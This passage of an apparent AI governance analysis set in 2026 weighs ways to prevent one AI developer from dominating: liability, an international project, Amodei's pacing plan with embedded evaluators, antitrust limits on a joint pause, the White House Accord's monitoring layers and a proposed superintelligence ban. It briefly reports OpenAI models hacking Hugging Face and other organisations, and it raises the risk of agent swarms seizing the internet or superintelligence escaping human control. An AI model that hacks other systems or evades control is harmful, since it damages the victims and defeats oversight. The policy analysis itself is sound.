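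If a company promised to share its profits, ordinary auditors could verify the payments. It would be harder to make the company pay once it was powerful enough to refuse, or to keep it from dropping the promise before then. In 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit. Its 2025 reorganisation removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares instead. A tax would be harder for a company to get out of than a promise, but it would mostly benefit the country that collected it.

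Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, targets unsafe deployment and affects dominance only by making haste more expensive. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety legislation shouldn't protect them from such claims. Courts verify compliance only after the harm has occurred. Both Mowshowitz and Amodei think liability is necessary but insufficient.

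Liability is insufficient partly because a company can't pay more than it is worth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing a $100 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay at most $20 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest, and some of those would leave no courts to enforce a claim.

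### A joint international project

Governments could also merge the leading efforts into one project, as in the research consortium Altman described to OpenAI's staff. Members would pool chips and researchers, share the results and forbid frontier training anywhere else. They would have no reason to race one another, and no member could dominate with the project's AI as long as none could run it alone. OpenAI's old stop-and-assist promise is a small, private version of this.

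Each government in a joint project could place its own staff inside it to watch the others. Finding a secret second project would be much harder, and a government that suspected one might start its own.

Forethought's main objection to a single Western project, that it would concentrate power, also applies to an international project. But unlike a national project, an international one has members who may distrust one another enough to prevent a takeover. For example, they could require four of five governments to approve any use of the most capable model. Any two governments could then block a takeover, but they could also block a sensible response to an emergency.

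Time is probably the biggest obstacle. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often suggest as a model, took almost five years from the first proposal to its founding in 1954. The International Atomic Energy Agency took nearly four, and an earlier American plan, in 1946, to put atomic energy under an international authority failed because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept it. If AI can automate AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, governments would need a slowdown just to have time to negotiate.

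### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei proposed such a slowdown on 12 September 2026. He worried about how fast AI had begun to improve AI, and about the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

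**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated* that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

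One option is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination would need government support to be legal.

Under **global coordination**, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In his November essay, Amodei describes this step as working with China on safety while keeping export controls.

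Evaluators inside a company could also notice a growing lead that outsiders can't see. But a company that invites evaluators can end the arrangement, and it may control what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. A law could give evaluators the right to stay and require them to report to the government.

In November, Amodei proposed putting much of this into American law. He wants legislation to include at least risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He had already argued in June that the government should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

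The speed limit matters most for dominance, because the largest gaps appear when one company's research speeds up before anyone else's. In the earlier example, the leader moved at ten times normal speed, and a racing follower reduced the gap from 320 to 7 by cutting the lead from three months to one. Holding the leader to twice normal speed reduces the gap to 3.2, even with the lead still at three months. So an effective speed limit could reduce the gap more than a close rival could, and it would also slow the race. But the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for each new model may be too short to have that effect.

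Häggström thinks Amodei's proposals are far too timid. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver has to stop. In September he took Amodei to be proposing to slow down to about 50 km/h, but he revised that estimate to 85 after seeing Anthropic's 14-day wait.

### How rivals responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Huamani reports that other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their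 companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

Altman had been moving toward this position since the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. So the September agreement probably wasn't only a reaction to good publicity for Anthropic. But it was an agreement in principle, which doesn't constrain a company until somebody proposes an actual limit. A company that is behind, like Musk's, also has an interest in slowing the leaders.

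Two months earlier, employees of these companies had stated in a July letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Companies that wanted to slow down together would first have to agree on what to measure and how to check it.

### Why a pact might be illegal

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why American companies can't simply sign an agreement to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements among competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement of that kind.

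Safety may not be an acceptable defence against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more lenient toward an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people outside the market, but a company relying on that would risk years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials promised not to.

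Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Developers resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Any company can carry on |
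| Each company has a separate contract with a shared auditor | Moderate | One company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High | A court may condemn it automatically |

Features such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause dependable, but they are also the best evidence that competitors made an illegal agreement. The cleanest solution in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Clearer guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would also help, and the two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaborations between competitors. Felstead also warns that fear of antitrust action may deter milder cooperation, such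 as joint safety testing.

The fear is realistic. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argued that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

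Amodei asked for only a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, but Felstead, who wants more cooperation on safety, also opposes a general exemption.

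### What exists in December 2026

The main agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

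1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

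The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as a success in itself, according to Basu.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. A board committee that hears directly from staff and auditors could overrule such executives if it is willing to, though OpenAI's board lost that kind of fight in 2023.

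The Accord does almost nothing to prevent dominance. Its signatories set no limit on how fast they develop AI and made no promise to share their best models. A company whose controls worked could pass every audit while its lead grew.

Embedded evaluation has gone further at Anthropic. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, though so far under a voluntary arrangement. Investors don't seem to have objected to the company's caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the delay to its next model. One morning's trading is only weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will never tolerate a slowdown.

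### Banning superintelligence

The strongest alternative is to ban everyone from building superintelligence. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

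A ban on superintelligence would address two dangers more directly than any other measure here. If nobody has superintelligence, nobody can use it to dominate, and no superintelligent system can escape human control. Inspectors could concentrate on the large data centres that frontier training needs, although better algorithms might eventually let somebody break the ban with fewer chips.

The hardest part is deciding what to forbid. A list of precursor traits that is too short could let companies legally come very close to superintelligence, while one that is too long would ban useful systems that already exist, as the libertarian magazine *Reason* complains. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which is closer to Amodei's speed limit. Trump has rejected calls for AI regulation, so neither bill is likely to become law soon. An American ban would also bind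 only developers in the United States.

### Would coordination entrench the leaders?

Companies at the top of a market often like rules that keep others out. Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace partly because Amodei's company is winning the race. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and the Trump administration has expressed the same suspicion with the phrase "moat-digging". The charge is especially serious for anyone worried about a unipolar outcome, because three companies that coordinate closely might stop checking one another and begin to act as one.

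Whether pacing protects the leaders depends heavily on which developers the limits cover. Suppose developer A has the best model, B is three months behind and C is nine months behind. The table shows where each would be after a year, measured in months of normal progress beyond today's best model.

| Rule | A | B | C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Everyone moves at half speed | 6 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
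| Half speed only beyond today's best model | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If everyone slows down, C is still behind today's best model after a year. If the limit applies only beyond today's frontier, C closes half of A's lead while A waits. The second kind of limit would make dominance less likely, so a leader that sincerely wants to prevent it should prefer that limit.

Rules can still favour incumbents in other ways. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more, so lawmakers could exempt developers well below the frontier. An antitrust waiver could be designed to prevent price-fixing by covering only specified safety topics, expiring after a year or two and requiring companies to send regulators records of their meetings. A statute answers the objection better than any waiver because companies wouldn't need to negotiate the limits among themselves, though they would still lobby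 over its contents.

### What if one developer refuses?

A pact among the leading companies doesn't bind anyone who stays outside it. A federal law would bind American companies that never signed, but not Chinese ones.

Suppose the outsider is *L* months behind and keeps moving at normal speed, while the pact's members slow to a fraction *f* of it. The outsider draws level after

*L* / (1 − *f*) months.

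An outsider that is three months behind and moving at full speed catches up with the pact's members in six months if they move at half speed, and in fifteen if they move at 80%. The total delay is three months in both cases, because the members make three months' progress in the six months, or twelve months' progress in the fifteen. The most time a pact can gain without handing over the lead is therefore the outsider's lag.

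One holdout therefore limits a pact but doesn't make it useless. The members can watch the outsider and speed up again before it overtakes them, having gained three extra months for safety work. The outsider might also slow down, because it would have less to copy from the leaders. But the members would have to judge the outsider's progress from released models, and they could be wrong by months.

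Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With Moonshot about three months behind, American companies can't gain that much by themselves. They would need either export controls that set Chinese developers back much further or an agreement that China will slow down too. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China's AI development. Washington and Beijing haven't yet disclosed any detailed talks about a joint slowdown. Each government would also want proof that the other had slowed down, perhaps from inspectors in its data centres, but neither has agreed to let inspectors in.
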